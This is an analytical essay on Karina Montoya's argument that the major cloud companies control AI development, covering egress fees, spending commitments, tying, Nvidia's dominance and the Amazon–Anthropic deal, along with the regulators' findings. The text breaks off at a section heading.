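# Karina Montoya on cloud, chip and platform control over AI development

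## Who Karina Montoya is and what the argument says

Karina Montoya is a Peruvian journalist and policy analyst who works on competition policy at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington. Since 2023 she has argued, mostly with colleagues, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control the computing that AI developers need and can therefore set the terms on which everyone else builds AI. The three companies are the largest sellers of cloud computing, which means they rent out processing, storage and software over the internet from their own data centres. The industry calls companies of that size "hyperscalers" and uses "compute" to mean the processing power behind AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

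### From business reporting to antitrust

Montoya came to AI from business journalism. In Peru she covered infrastructure, banking, telecoms and technology for *Gestión*, *Semana Económica* and *Somos*, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Karina Montoya* staff page. She also covered corporate corruption scandals, according to ProMarket's *Karina Montoya* author page. She has a journalism degree from the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru (2013) and a master's from Columbia University (2019), where she concentrated on business and economics. In the United States she interned at Bloomberg News and later did research and writing at IDB Invest, which belongs to the Inter-American Development Bank's group.

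She was for years a senior reporter and policy analyst at the institute's Center for Journalism and Liberty, and many author pages still give that outdated title. The staff page now places her in the Center for Media and Digital Governance, and Tech Policy Press' *Karina Montoya* contributor page lists her as program manager. She still researches and reports on antitrust and data privacy, but she also runs the center's communications and events and helps with its fundraising. Courtney Radsch, who directed the Center for Journalism and Liberty, now directs the newer center, according to her Brookings profile.

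AI is only one of Montoya's subjects. The commentaries on Project Syndicate's *Karina Montoya* page cover secrecy at a Google trial (December 2023) and the ticket seller Live Nation-Ticketmaster (July 2024, written with Daniel Hanley). The pieces are all about companies that stand between other businesses and something those businesses need. She treats AI the same way, as a market with suppliers and customers, and says little about how the models work.

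### The main texts and their authors

The earliest text on AI and the cloud is Montoya (2023), which she wrote alone for *The Corner Newsletter*, the institute's bulletin, dated 25 May 2023. It largely reports on a panel about cloud business practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, had held earlier that month, so its claims are often her account of what panellists told the FTC. The framing is her own. She thought reporters had largely missed the meeting while they followed hearings in Congress about generative AI, and that the rush to build tools like ChatGPT had made an old worry about the cloud more urgent.

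The fullest statement of the case is *AI in the Public Interest*, a report that Montoya wrote with Barry Lynn, the Open Markets Institute's executive director, and their colleague Max von Thun. The institute published it on 15 November 2023. The three wanted to connect the debate about the promise and dangers of generative AI with the mostly separate debate about monopoly in digital markets. They argued that a handful of large technology companies have already put themselves in a position to control the future of AI, partly by exploiting their existing monopoly power and partly by co-opting other actors. Outsiders can't tell which of the three contributed which claim, so the thesis has to be attributed to all of them. They expected this control to worsen problems that people already blamed on the same companies, such as misinformation, the decline of news and the surveillance of users for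 advertising. They asked regulators to give priority to threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions, and to use existing law wherever possible before writing more.

In *Market Concentration in Cloud Services and Its Impact on Investigative Journalism*, from March 2024, Radsch and Montoya (2024) apply the argument to newsrooms that sift through huge document leaks. The article is the most carefully footnoted and most concrete of the texts. Paul Radu, a co-founder of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, told Radsch and Montoya that his organisation alone paid over $12,000 a month for computing power, and that most similar centres couldn't consider processing large volumes of data themselves. Only part of the article covers AI, but that part matters because it connects cloud contracts to AI startups.

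In several 2025 commentaries under her own name, Montoya argues that Google should have to sell its Chrome browser and that its AI investments need public oversight. The Open Markets Institute includes these commentaries in its list of her work.

The Open Markets Institute has also published a good deal of work on the subject that Montoya did not sign. Radsch and von Thun wrote the later brief *AI and Market Concentration*, which builds on the 2023 report. In a 2025 submission to the US government on its AI Action Plan, the institute described partnerships between large technology companies and startups as "de facto mergers", stronger language than Montoya and Radsch had used a year before. Crediting all of this work to Montoya would overstate her contribution and could attribute to her claims she did not make.

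### The supply chain and the three layers of the cloud

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of suppliers. For example, a startup might sell law firms a program for summarising contracts. The startup probably pays a model developer each time a customer uses the program, rather than training its own AI model. The developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train and run the model, and usually rents them from a cloud company. The cloud company buys most of those chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which has them made by a manufacturer such as the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. The manufacturer depends on a few makers of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

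That gives four main stages: chips, cloud, models and applications. A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) describes what dominant companies could do at each. They could charge high prices, which pass down the chain. If compute and good data cost so much that few companies can build a large model, those few can also charge more to the startup with the contract program. A vertically integrated company, meaning one that works at several stages, could also discriminate by selling to its own downstream business on better terms than it gives to that business's competitors.

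Lynn, von Thun and Montoya put most weight on vertical integration. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya made much the same point at the conference held around their report, according to Iyer (2023), who summarised both in *The AI Supply Chain*. Bedoya said that a model needs data, compute and a platform or interface through which people can use it, and that he was sure everyone in the room could think of companies that had all of these.

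The cloud stage has layers of its own. Montoya uses the standard division into three, which overlap:

- Infrastructure is the bare rental of storage, networking and computing power, on which customers install their own software.
- Platform services add the tools for building and running applications on someone else's servers. Montoya's example is Netflix, which relies on Amazon Web Services for its basic operations.
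- Software is the finished product that a user opens, such as Microsoft's Office 365 or Google's Workspace.

An AI developer training a model mostly needs the infrastructure layer. But the same three companies sell at all three layers, so a developer may rent servers from a company whose office software will compete with the developer's product.

### The argument in five steps

Montoya nowhere sets the argument out as a numbered chain. Put together from the texts, it goes like this:

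1. Building and running advanced AI takes large amounts of compute, and developers get it through the cloud. Montoya wrote this alone in May 2023.
2. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply most of the cloud. She wrote this alone too, and repeated it with both sets of co-authors.
3. Because AI startups depend so deeply on these companies' infrastructure, the companies have "outsized power to set contract terms". The wording is Radsch and Montoya's.
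4. The same companies fund AI startups or work in partnership with them, and also build AI models themselves. This claim is shared, in the 2023 report and in the 2024 article.
5. The companies therefore gain influence over how AI develops. This is shared as well, and its strength varies from text to text.

The 2023 report says the companies have "already positioned themselves" to control AI's future. Four months later, Radsch and Montoya made a weaker claim, that generative AI "risks" strengthening the hyperscalers' influence over the direction of AI systems. The footnote to that sentence refers back to the 2023 report, so it adds no new evidence. Their sentence about startups' deep dependence has no footnote.

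The step from setting terms to steering AI is also the hardest to make. An electricity company with few rivals can overcharge an aluminium smelter, and the smelter will make less aluminium, but the company doesn't decide what the smelter makes. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google only sold compute, the worst one could expect from their power is probably high prices and less AI from everyone else, which would be a real harm but a smaller one than control over AI's future. The argument for steering also requires that the supplier sell rival products or own part of its customer, which gives it a reason to favour some developers and some kinds of AI over others. So the conclusion depends heavily on the companies' investments and their own models, and much less on the size of their cloud businesses.

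Montoya's solo article contains two pieces of evidence for that addition. Google had announced that it would sell access to its Pathways Language Model, then one of its most powerful, only to developers who used Google's cloud. Google was using a strong model to bring customers to its cloud, which is the reverse of using the cloud to control models, but it was still using its position at two stages together. The other case is older and does not involve AI. Salil Deshpande, a venture capitalist on the FTC panel, said that Amazon could "hijack" open-source programs made to run on several clouds and sell them as part of its own service. Montoya cites the database company MongoDB, whose shares fell in 2019 when Amazon launched a competing product. Amazon said it had used an older version of the open-source code and designed the service "from the ground up". On either account, Amazon competed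 with a company whose software ran on its cloud, which is the situation AI developers would have to fear.

### How large the three companies are

Montoya put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 65 percent of the worldwide cloud market in May 2023. She and Radsch put it at 67 percent for the end of 2023, and at 73 percent for the public cloud, meaning services sold to many customers over the internet. For both later figures they cited *Cloud Market Gets its Mojo Back* (2024), a quarterly release from the market research firm Synergy Research Group.

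Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports Synergy's latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026: 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google, or 61 percent together. The six-point drop from the earlier 2023 figure doesn't show that the three lost share, because Synergy had reclassified some of Microsoft's cloud revenue as software, which lowered Microsoft's share of infrastructure. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024) explains this change in a footnote. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives a later series, with 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 a year later and 63 in 2025. The combined share is now back where it was three years ago, in a market that has grown from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. For public cloud, Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest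 Growth Rate in Eight Years* gives the most recent figure, 67 percent, which the same reclassification makes hard to compare with the earlier 73.

Synergy's figures cover infrastructure, platform services and privately hosted cloud, but not software. Montoya gives the share after describing the infrastructure, platform and software layers, so a reader would naturally assume it covers all three. The 2023 report seems to contain a similar error. Iyer quotes it as giving the three companies over two-thirds of a $600 billion market, but Synergy's market in late 2023 was $68 to $74 billion a quarter, or less than $300 billion a year. The $600 billion is close to the research firm Gartner's figure for all cloud spending, $564 billion in 2023, which Radsch and Montoya cite. The share probably comes from the narrower market and the revenue from the wider one. The mismatch matters little for AI, since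 developers mainly rent infrastructure, but the dollar figure is about twice what it should be.

Even if the 61 percent figure is correct, it doesn't show a monopoly. A monopolist can raise prices or worsen terms without losing much business, because customers have nowhere else to go. Three companies with 61 percent between them may be taking customers from one another, and these three are doing so to some extent. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google gained three points of share while Amazon lost three and Microsoft one. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the results, so one large company counts for far more than several medium-sized ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293, and everyone else in Synergy's ranking adds fewer than 100 points. A single company with 61 percent would score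 3,721. The merger guidelines that the US agencies issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so the worldwide cloud market isn't highly concentrated by this test.

Montoya and her co-authors can fairly reply that power over customers doesn't require a monopoly. Companies that compete hard for new customers can still treat existing ones badly if leaving is expensive. A few large sellers may also end up offering similar terms without agreeing to, and Radsch and Montoya do say that regulators in the United States, Britain and France found common patterns of behaviour among the three. The worldwide cloud also may not be the right market to measure. A developer training a large model needs a very large group of AI chips in one place, and far fewer companies may be able to supply that than will host a website. Synergy's headline market shares combine the two kinds of business,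 so they don't show how concentrated the market for training is.

The newcomers include SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026 and now has 3 percent of the market. Anthropic and the AI-focused cloud company CoreWeave have 2 percent each, and OpenAI has about 1 percent. These are shares of sales, so a company may appear in the ranking even if it rents its machines from a hyperscaler. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects that many of the newcomers "will find profitability a huge challenge" and that some will merge. Still, the 2023 argument treated AI developers as dependent customers, and the Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* page has since named Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the powerful corporations now leading the change.

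## How cloud contracts keep customers from leaving

Lock-in means that switching suppliers costs enough to deter a customer from doing it. Montoya's *Generative AI Concerns Fuel Federal Trade Commission Scrutiny of Cloud Services* (2023) describes four practices that keep customers from leaving or weaken smaller competitors: discounts for committed spending, charges for moving data out, products sold only together, and the resale of other companies' open-source software. Montoya and Radsch discussed the first three again in 2024, with more footnotes.

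The best evidence came later, from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, which obtained contract data and internal documents from the companies. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that less than 1 percent of customers change cloud provider in a year. That rate alone doesn't show whether customers stay because they are trapped or because they are satisfied. But the CMA also examined several of the practices separately, and it agreed with Montoya about egress fees and disagreed about discounts.

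### Discounts for committed spending

A large customer promises to spend at least a set amount with one provider in return for a lower price. Among the agreements from 2017 to 2023 covered in the CMA's *Appendix V*, Amazon's longest ran for six to eight years and Microsoft's for eight to ten.

The customer then has a reason to buy all its cloud services from one company. Radsch and Montoya add that because usage is hard to predict, many customers have committed money left over, which they spend on more services from the same company. Their source is a submission to the FTC from Cloudflare, which competes with the hyperscalers for some of that business. But the CMA's customer research supports the claim. Some customers said they used certain services only to meet their spending targets, and others had moved more of their computing to the cloud than they needed to.

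An example with invented figures shows how a discount could shut out a rival. A customer uses $10 million of services a year at list price but pays $8 million, because it gets 20 percent off for committing all of that usage to one provider. If it moves $2 million of the usage to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full $8 million for the rest. Its bill from the first provider doesn't fall, so the rival would have to pay the customer to make switching cheaper.

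The price a rival has to offer depends on how much of the customer's usage can move. Suppose the customer gets a discount of a fraction *d* off the list price, can move a fraction *s* of its usage, and would lose the discount on the rest by doing so. The rival then has to charge less than 1 − *d*/*s* of the list price. With a 20 percent discount, that is 60 percent of the list price if half the usage can move, and 80 percent if all of it can, since the rival then only has to beat the discount the customer already gets.

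The example is extreme because the customer commits all of its spending. If it promised only $8 million of its $10 million, and the discount applied to whatever it spent, it could move $2 million and keep the discount on the rest. A rival could then win that $2 million by offering slightly more than 20 percent off. Microsoft told the CMA that real commitments cover only part of a customer's demand. The CMA compared commitments with actual spending and found some customers who had spent far more than they promised, some whose promise covered most of their demand, and some who had fallen short. The published version blacks out the size of each group, and the CMA could use Microsoft's records to make the comparison for only about half of the company's contracts.

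Rivals can also compete for the growth in a customer's demand. British cloud spending has risen by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. If a customer spends $10 million this year, commits to spending the same amount next year, and grows at that rate, it will use about $13 million of cloud services next year, and rivals can bid for the extra $3 million without affecting the commitment. The CMA's *Appendix U* describes a version of this argument made by Amazon, that a rival at least as profitable as Amazon could profitably compete for a customer's additional demand even if the existing demand did not move. The CMA analyzed Amazon's data itself and concluded in its final decision that providers can profitably compete against these agreements, which therefore do not harm competition in their current form.

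The regulator with the best data didn't find that the contracts shut rivals out, which seriously weakens the case against the first practice Radsch and Montoya list. Some customers may still be stuck in bad contracts. But because volume discounts lower prices, customers who lost them would at first pay more.

Montoya's most striking example of a discount is hard to confirm. She reported that Salil Deshpande, the venture capitalist on the FTC's panel, had described rewards for customers who commit to large long-term spending with Amazon's cloud. They included up to 50 percent off products that other merchants sell on "the Amazon marketplace", which seems to mean Amazon's retail site. In 2024, Radsch and Montoya more plausibly placed the same discount on the AWS Marketplace, Amazon's catalogue of other companies' cloud software. However, their footnote cites Montoya's newsletter, which relies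 on Deshpande. Neither article cites an Amazon price list or contract, so Deshpande is their only source for the 50 percent figure.

### Egress fees

An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. Montoya put it at 5 to 20 cents per gigabyte for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ramzanali (2025) points out in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that moving data in usually carries no separate charge, although he accepts that transfers do cost the companies something. Radsch and Montoya, citing Britain's telecoms regulator Ofcom, say that the largest providers' fees can be five to ten times those of smaller competitors. With a gap that wide, cost probably doesn't explain the whole fee.

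At Montoya's rates, moving 100,000 gigabytes costs $5,000 to $20,000. For a customer with a cloud bill of $12,000 a month, that is about two to seven weeks of normal spending. Switching to a rival 20 percent cheaper would save the customer $2,400 a month, enough to cover even the highest fee within nine months. The fee therefore deters customers from leaving, but it probably isn't enough by itself to explain why almost none do.

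Transfer charges do more damage to a customer who wants to use two clouds at once. Radsch and Montoya describe a business that stores its data with one company but prefers another's analytics. If it had to move 100,000 gigabytes every month, it would pay $60,000 to $240,000 a year in transfer charges alone. It will probably buy analytics from the company that holds its data, even if the product is worse, and the rival will lose a sale it would have won on quality.

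The CMA largely agreed with Montoya here. It found that egress fees reduce customers' ability and incentive to switch clouds or use several, especially for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. The fees also make it less worthwhile for providers to compete for each other's customers. The CMA also found technical barriers. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and staff who know one don't automatically know another. A customer may have to rewrite software and retrain staff even if the transfer is free.

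Many customers, especially large ones, already use more than one cloud, as providers can point out, but the CMA found that large customers still spend most of their money with one main provider. The CMA's *Appendix I* also sets a low threshold, counting a customer as using several clouds if it spends over $1,000 on a second one, so a company that spends $5 million at Amazon and $1,001 at Google would qualify.

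Amazon and Microsoft have since changed their fees in Britain, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both now give British customers who switch at least 180 days to move their data out free, up from 90 at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft, even if the customer moves only one service. For customers who use several clouds side by side, both companies agreed to lower their fees to no more than cost. In the illustration, the one-off $5,000 to $20,000 would fall to zero, and the monthly charge would fall by whatever part of it was profit. Free transfers don't reduce the engineering work of switching, but the CMA expects AI coding agents to do so "at least to a degree".

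### Tying and bundling

Tying makes one product conditional on buying another, and bundling sells products together on terms that favour the package. Montoya's first example is Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. She wrote that Microsoft required Teams users to subscribe to Office 365. Rivals are hurt mostly by the reverse, when Office customers get Teams with the suite. A company that buys the suite for Word and Excel then has little reason to pay for Zoom as well. Microsoft began to separate the products in Europe in 2023, and in 2025 the European Commission accepted commitments from Microsoft to address the problem. Microsoft has voluntarily extended them to Britain.

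Microsoft's licensing of server software is more relevant to renting servers than the Teams case, which concerns office software, but neither of Montoya's articles covers it. Many businesses want to run Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and SQL Server in the cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge Amazon and Google more for some of these programs than it charges some of its own cloud customers for the finished service. A rival with cheaper servers can still lose customers because it has to pay Microsoft for the software and pass on at least part of that cost. The CMA concluded that the practice reduces competition.

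This is probably the best evidence for Montoya's general point that a company can use strength in one product to win sales of another. It is also awkward for her, because the injured rivals are Amazon and Google. They share some practices with Microsoft, but the three companies don't act as a bloc. Google complained to the FTC about Microsoft's restrictions in July 2023, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

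A cloud provider can also bundle its cloud services with access to its other products. Ramzanali, citing an Open Markets Institute report, writes that Amazon reportedly made WarnerMedia extend its cloud contract before the streaming service HBO Max could launch on Amazon's Fire TV.

In AI, the example is Google's 2023 plan to sell access to its Pathways Language Model (PaLM) only to its cloud customers. A developer on Amazon's cloud who wanted the model would have to become a Google customer too, and might then move other work there for convenience. Egress fees give the developer little reason to move text, since a gigabyte holds about a billion characters of plain English and would cost at most 20 cents to send to Google. The developer has more reason to move a large archive of video or scanned documents that the model has to work through, because it is then worthwhile to store the archive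 on the same cloud as the model.

Google followed the same practice. Ramzanali found that in August 2025 its Gemini Pro model was natively available only on Google's own cloud, though he adds that customers can deploy virtually any model outside these built-in services. The CMA found that AI had so far played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, but expected that role to grow. Montoya spotted the practice early, but in 2025 it didn't yet seem to be influencing many customers' choice of cloud.

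### MongoDB and the resale of open-source software

An open-source developer gives away a program and its code, and often makes money by selling a fuller version. If the licence allows, a cloud company can run the free program on its own servers and sell it as a service to its existing customers. Those customers can then stay with one supplier and don't have to move their data. The developer loses sales that would have funded further work on the free program.

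Montoya's example is MongoDB. She cites CNBC for Amazon's account, in which Amazon refers both to older open-source code and to a design "from the ground up". Those claims are hard to reconcile, because a service that contains MongoDB's code isn't new from the ground up. If Amazon instead wrote its own code to accept the same commands, then "hijack", Deshpande's word for the general practice, is too strong here. Amazon would have built a rival product that MongoDB's users could adopt without rewriting their software, which would make them less dependent on MongoDB.

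The fall in MongoDB's share price shows that investors expected it to lose sales, not that Amazon did anything improper. AI developers could end up in MongoDB's position if they release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run. Ramzanali notes that all three hyperscalers sell access to open-weight models, so a cloud company may earn money from a model that another company developed.

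### The newsroom survey

As evidence on small customers, Radsch and Montoya cite a monthly cloud bill of over $12,000 at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and a pilot survey of investigative outlets around the world from early 2024. On average, the outlets expected their cloud spending to double over the next couple of years, and more than three quarters had never switched provider.

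The Global Forum for Media Development ran the survey with several other organisations, including the center where Radsch and Montoya then worked. The article doesn't give the sample size or explain how the organisers chose the outlets. A pilot survey can show that some outlets have a problem and suggest what to ask in a larger survey, but its percentages can't represent investigative journalism in general. If only twelve outlets replied, for example, "more than three quarters" could mean ten outlets.

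Even the smallest newsrooms expected to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on storage and processing. This seems odd, because OCCRP spent roughly $144,000 a year and its co-founder thought such work was beyond most centres. The newsrooms may have described what they would need rather than what they could afford.

The expected doubling of cloud bills isn't evidence of lock-in, because the outlets also planned to process more audio, video and images, and a bill can double at constant prices if usage doubles. The switching figure is more relevant. If 1 percent of customers switched each year, which is the CMA's upper limit, about nine in ten would never have switched after a decade. If nearly a quarter of the surveyed outlets had switched, they had probably done so more often than the average British customer. The two groups are too different for a proper comparison, but the survey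 gives no reason to think newsrooms are unusually locked in.

Some outlets also have good reasons to stay. More than half named security and reliability as a top consideration, and Radsch and Montoya acknowledge that large providers offer defences against attack that smaller ones struggle to match. A newsroom with leaked documents about a hostile government may reasonably pay extra for that. The same outlets worried about leaving confidential material with companies that build their own AI models. That worry makes lock-in matter more, because a newsroom that stops trusting its provider needs to be able to leave quickly.

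Minimum-spend discounts probably do little to keep newsrooms with a cloud provider. According to the CMA's *Appendix B*, these agreements go mostly to larger customers, and Radsch and Montoya say newsrooms would have to bargain collectively to get meaningful discounts.

### What the regulators found, and what followed

Radsch and Montoya wrote in March 2024 that regulators had found common patterns of behaviour, but much of the evidence at that point still consisted of complaints. The FTC had opened its inquiry a year earlier by asking for public comments. In November 2023 its chair, Lina Khan, named software licensing, egress fees and minimum-spend contracts as potential threats. Amazon and Microsoft had told the agency that the market was competitive.

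In a market study, France's competition authority warned that the hyperscalers could gain a decisive advantage from their access to data that competitors can't easily reproduce. It also criticised cloud credits, the free usage that providers offer to startups and other new customers, because customers receive them just as they are making choices that will last for years. The CMA later decided that credits weren't harming competition at the time but could if they grew. In its October 2023 *Cloud services market study final report*, Ofcom worried that barriers to switching would let the market leaders entrench themselves, and it referred the market to the CMA.

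Microsoft told the CMA that the cloud is not a "winner takes all" market, because much computing still runs on customers' own machines and providers compete fiercely to move it to the cloud. This is a fair point about new business, but that competition does much less for a customer who moved years ago and now wants to leave.

In July 2025 the CMA decided that competition was not working well. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power and had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. It made no such findings about Google, whose share of the market under review was below 10 percent, so the decision supports Montoya on two of her three companies. The CMA also calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5 percent too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It did not measure an actual overcharge, and some prices had fallen.

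The decision is less informative about AI developers. The CMA treated the rental of specialised AI chips as a separate service that few customers used, most of them AI model developers. Its findings on switching describe ordinary businesses, whose problems may be quite different from those of a company training a large model.

The CMA's investigators recommended that it consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in the cloud, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps, including the changes to exit fees. The CMA can't force the companies to keep to these steps, but both agreed to write the new terms into British customers' contracts, which gives customers a contractual right to them. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, still called such commitments "difficult to enforce" in The Stack's *AWS,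 Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Kip Meek, who chaired the investigation, thought the approach sensible.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both companies had dropped their switching fees and begun to connect their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. The obvious test is whether more customers have switched since the fees ended. The CMA was still gathering evidence, until 3 December, on how easily developers can move.

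The voluntary steps left Microsoft's software licensing almost untouched, and the CMA is dealing with it separately. The CMA has proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). It wants to look early at how Microsoft licenses programs to rival clouds, and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with those of other companies.

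## Scarce chips and the dependence of AI startups

In late 2023, AI developers often couldn't find a company with advanced chips available, unlike a newsroom that wants to leave Amazon, which can find spare servers elsewhere. Developers reported waiting months to rent the chips from the major cloud providers, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by the agency's technology staff. One said access was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance.

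A shortage normally pushes prices up until some buyers give up. The clouds had waiting lists, which means they hadn't raised prices that far and were choosing whom to serve. A supplier in that position can ask for a long contract or a share of the customer's business as well as money. In a document that FTC staff obtained, a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. Another document, from 2023, describes a growing number of startups that the company couldn't serve because they needed short bursts of capacity and couldn't commit to long-term deals. Small buyers probably paid more and waited longer.

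This evidence is two or three years old. More recent signs of scarcity come from higher up the supply chain, where Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, is reserving supplies far ahead. Its purchase commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of a regulatory filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's products currently cost about $29 billion a quarter to make, so these commitments cover more than three years of supplies at that rate. They probably include some factory capacity that a smaller chip designer would have liked to book.

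### Nvidia's share, margins and software

The details of the Open Markets Institute's case about chips come from two of Montoya's colleagues, Jack FitzGerald and George Colville, who made it in early 2026. FitzGerald (2026), in *Google, Amazon, and Microsoft Use Proprietary AI Chips to Strengthen Cloud Monopolies*, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 85 percent. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) put Nvidia's share at 90 percent, but only of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips. That category excludes the chips Google designs for itself, so the two figures don't show that Nvidia's share fell.

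Profits are better evidence of market power than either share. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year before, and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Gross margin is the part of revenue left after production costs, so Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. FitzGerald gives a more extreme example, a Blackwell chip that costs an estimated $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. Some of the difference pays for research, but Nvidia's net income was still $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue, and companies with strong competitors rarely keep that much.

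Customers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers were using it. A developer who moves to another chip has to adapt and retest code, and may need engineers with different experience. Alternatives include OneAPI, which Intel began, and Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021.

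Nvidia also decides who gets its chips first. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, reports in *The real winners of the AI Race* that France's competition authority has investigated Nvidia and warned that its dominance could let it discriminate between customers. The authority had brought no charges when SOMO wrote the study in 2025.

Nvidia's sales figures don't suggest that it is withholding chips from everyone except the largest clouds. According to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group grew by 195 percent in a year, which implies that its share rose from about 31 percent to 44 percent. Nvidia has a good reason to want this shift, since its largest customers can bargain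 hardest and are designing chips to replace its own. But the figures don't show who finally uses the chips, and a smaller cloud may rent its machines to a hyperscaler.

### The hyperscalers' own chips

Google has used its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), since 2015. Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Montoya's colleague FitzGerald argues that these alternatives to Nvidia's chips mostly strengthen the cloud companies. He says customers can rent TPUs through Google's cloud but can't buy them. A developer who writes software for TPUs therefore depends on Google for both the chip and the cloud, whereas a developer who uses Nvidia's chips can rent the same chip from several companies.

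This is a good argument about what happens after a developer has chosen. Before that, the extra chips give the developer more options, and a large customer can use Google's offer to get a better one from Amazon or from a cloud that runs on Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, treat Google's chips as new competition in a market that Nvidia had nearly monopolised. Vertical integration can plausibly both weaken Nvidia and tie individual developers more closely to one cloud. The benefit goes mainly to developers with enough engineers to make their software run on several kinds of chip, while a startup with ten employees will probably choose one kind and stay with it.

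FitzGerald also worries that independent chip designers are disappearing. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal with one of them, Groq. The deal gave Nvidia rights to Groq's designs and brought over Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, who had helped design the original TPU. Even if Groq continues to exist, it seems unlikely to be much of a rival to Nvidia.

### OpenAI's memory deals

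AI servers also need memory chips, and in this case it was an AI developer that reserved them. *Open AI's Memory Chip RAMpage Drives Up Prices Across the Economy* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed letters of intent in October 2025 with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three largest makers of the standard type of memory. The letters covered 900,000 silicon wafers a month, around 40 percent of world production. Reportedly, neither manufacturer knew about the other's deal. The two raised their prices by about 60 percent in two months and planned a further 90 percent rise in early 2026, which together would roughly triple the price.

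Colville attributes the increases only partly to OpenAI, because everyone building data centres was buying memory. He raises the possibility of an antitrust case for predatory bidding, in which a company buys up an input so that its rivals have to pay more. His colleague Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, suggested the theory. Such a case would need evidence that OpenAI reserved more memory than it expected to use, or that it wanted to keep memory from others. Colville also gives an innocent explanation, that OpenAI foresaw a shortage and wanted a known price. No regulator had announced an investigation when he wrote in February 2026.

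Whatever their motive, the deals make it harder to describe AI developers simply as dependent. OpenAI had enough financial power to tie up a large part of a world market, leaving smaller companies, including other AI developers, to compete for the rest.

### Amazon's deal with Anthropic, step by step

Besides depending on the hyperscalers' infrastructure, AI startups "are either funded by or working in partnership with hyperscalers", Radsch and Montoya wrote in March 2024. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good example of how such an arrangement works. FTC staff collected most of the public terms:

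1. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and added another $4 billion in November 2024. Its shares reportedly carry no votes.
2. Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. That figure excludes any commitment that came with the second investment.
3. Amazon reportedly receives a share of Anthropic's revenue, possibly including sales that Anthropic makes directly to its own customers. The percentages aren't public.
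4. Anthropic agreed to train models on Amazon's Trainium chips and to help design later versions.
5. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, a service that offers its cloud customers a choice of models. DoorDash, for example, uses Bedrock for a voice assistant.

The first two steps send money in a circle. Suppose Amazon spends 60 cents (an invented figure) to provide each dollar of cloud service. It invests $4 billion in Anthropic, gets $4 billion back as cloud revenue and spends $2.4 billion providing the service. If the servers would otherwise have stood idle, the stake costs Amazon $2.4 billion. In a shortage, Amazon could have rented them to someone else for the same $4 billion, so the stake costs it the full $4 billion. Circular spending therefore saves the investor less when chips are scarce, although Amazon still gains a committed customer and an expert user for its chips.

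The fifth step can matter more than it seems. SOMO reports that EU institutions had a procurement agreement with Amazon, so the European Parliament chose Claude for its historical archives from the models available on Amazon's cloud. It could not have chosen a better model sold only elsewhere. An Anthropic spokesperson told SOMO that Amazon's investment and early access for Amazon's customers were agreed separately. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies they studied saw investments and cloud commitments as linked.

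### What the FTC staff found

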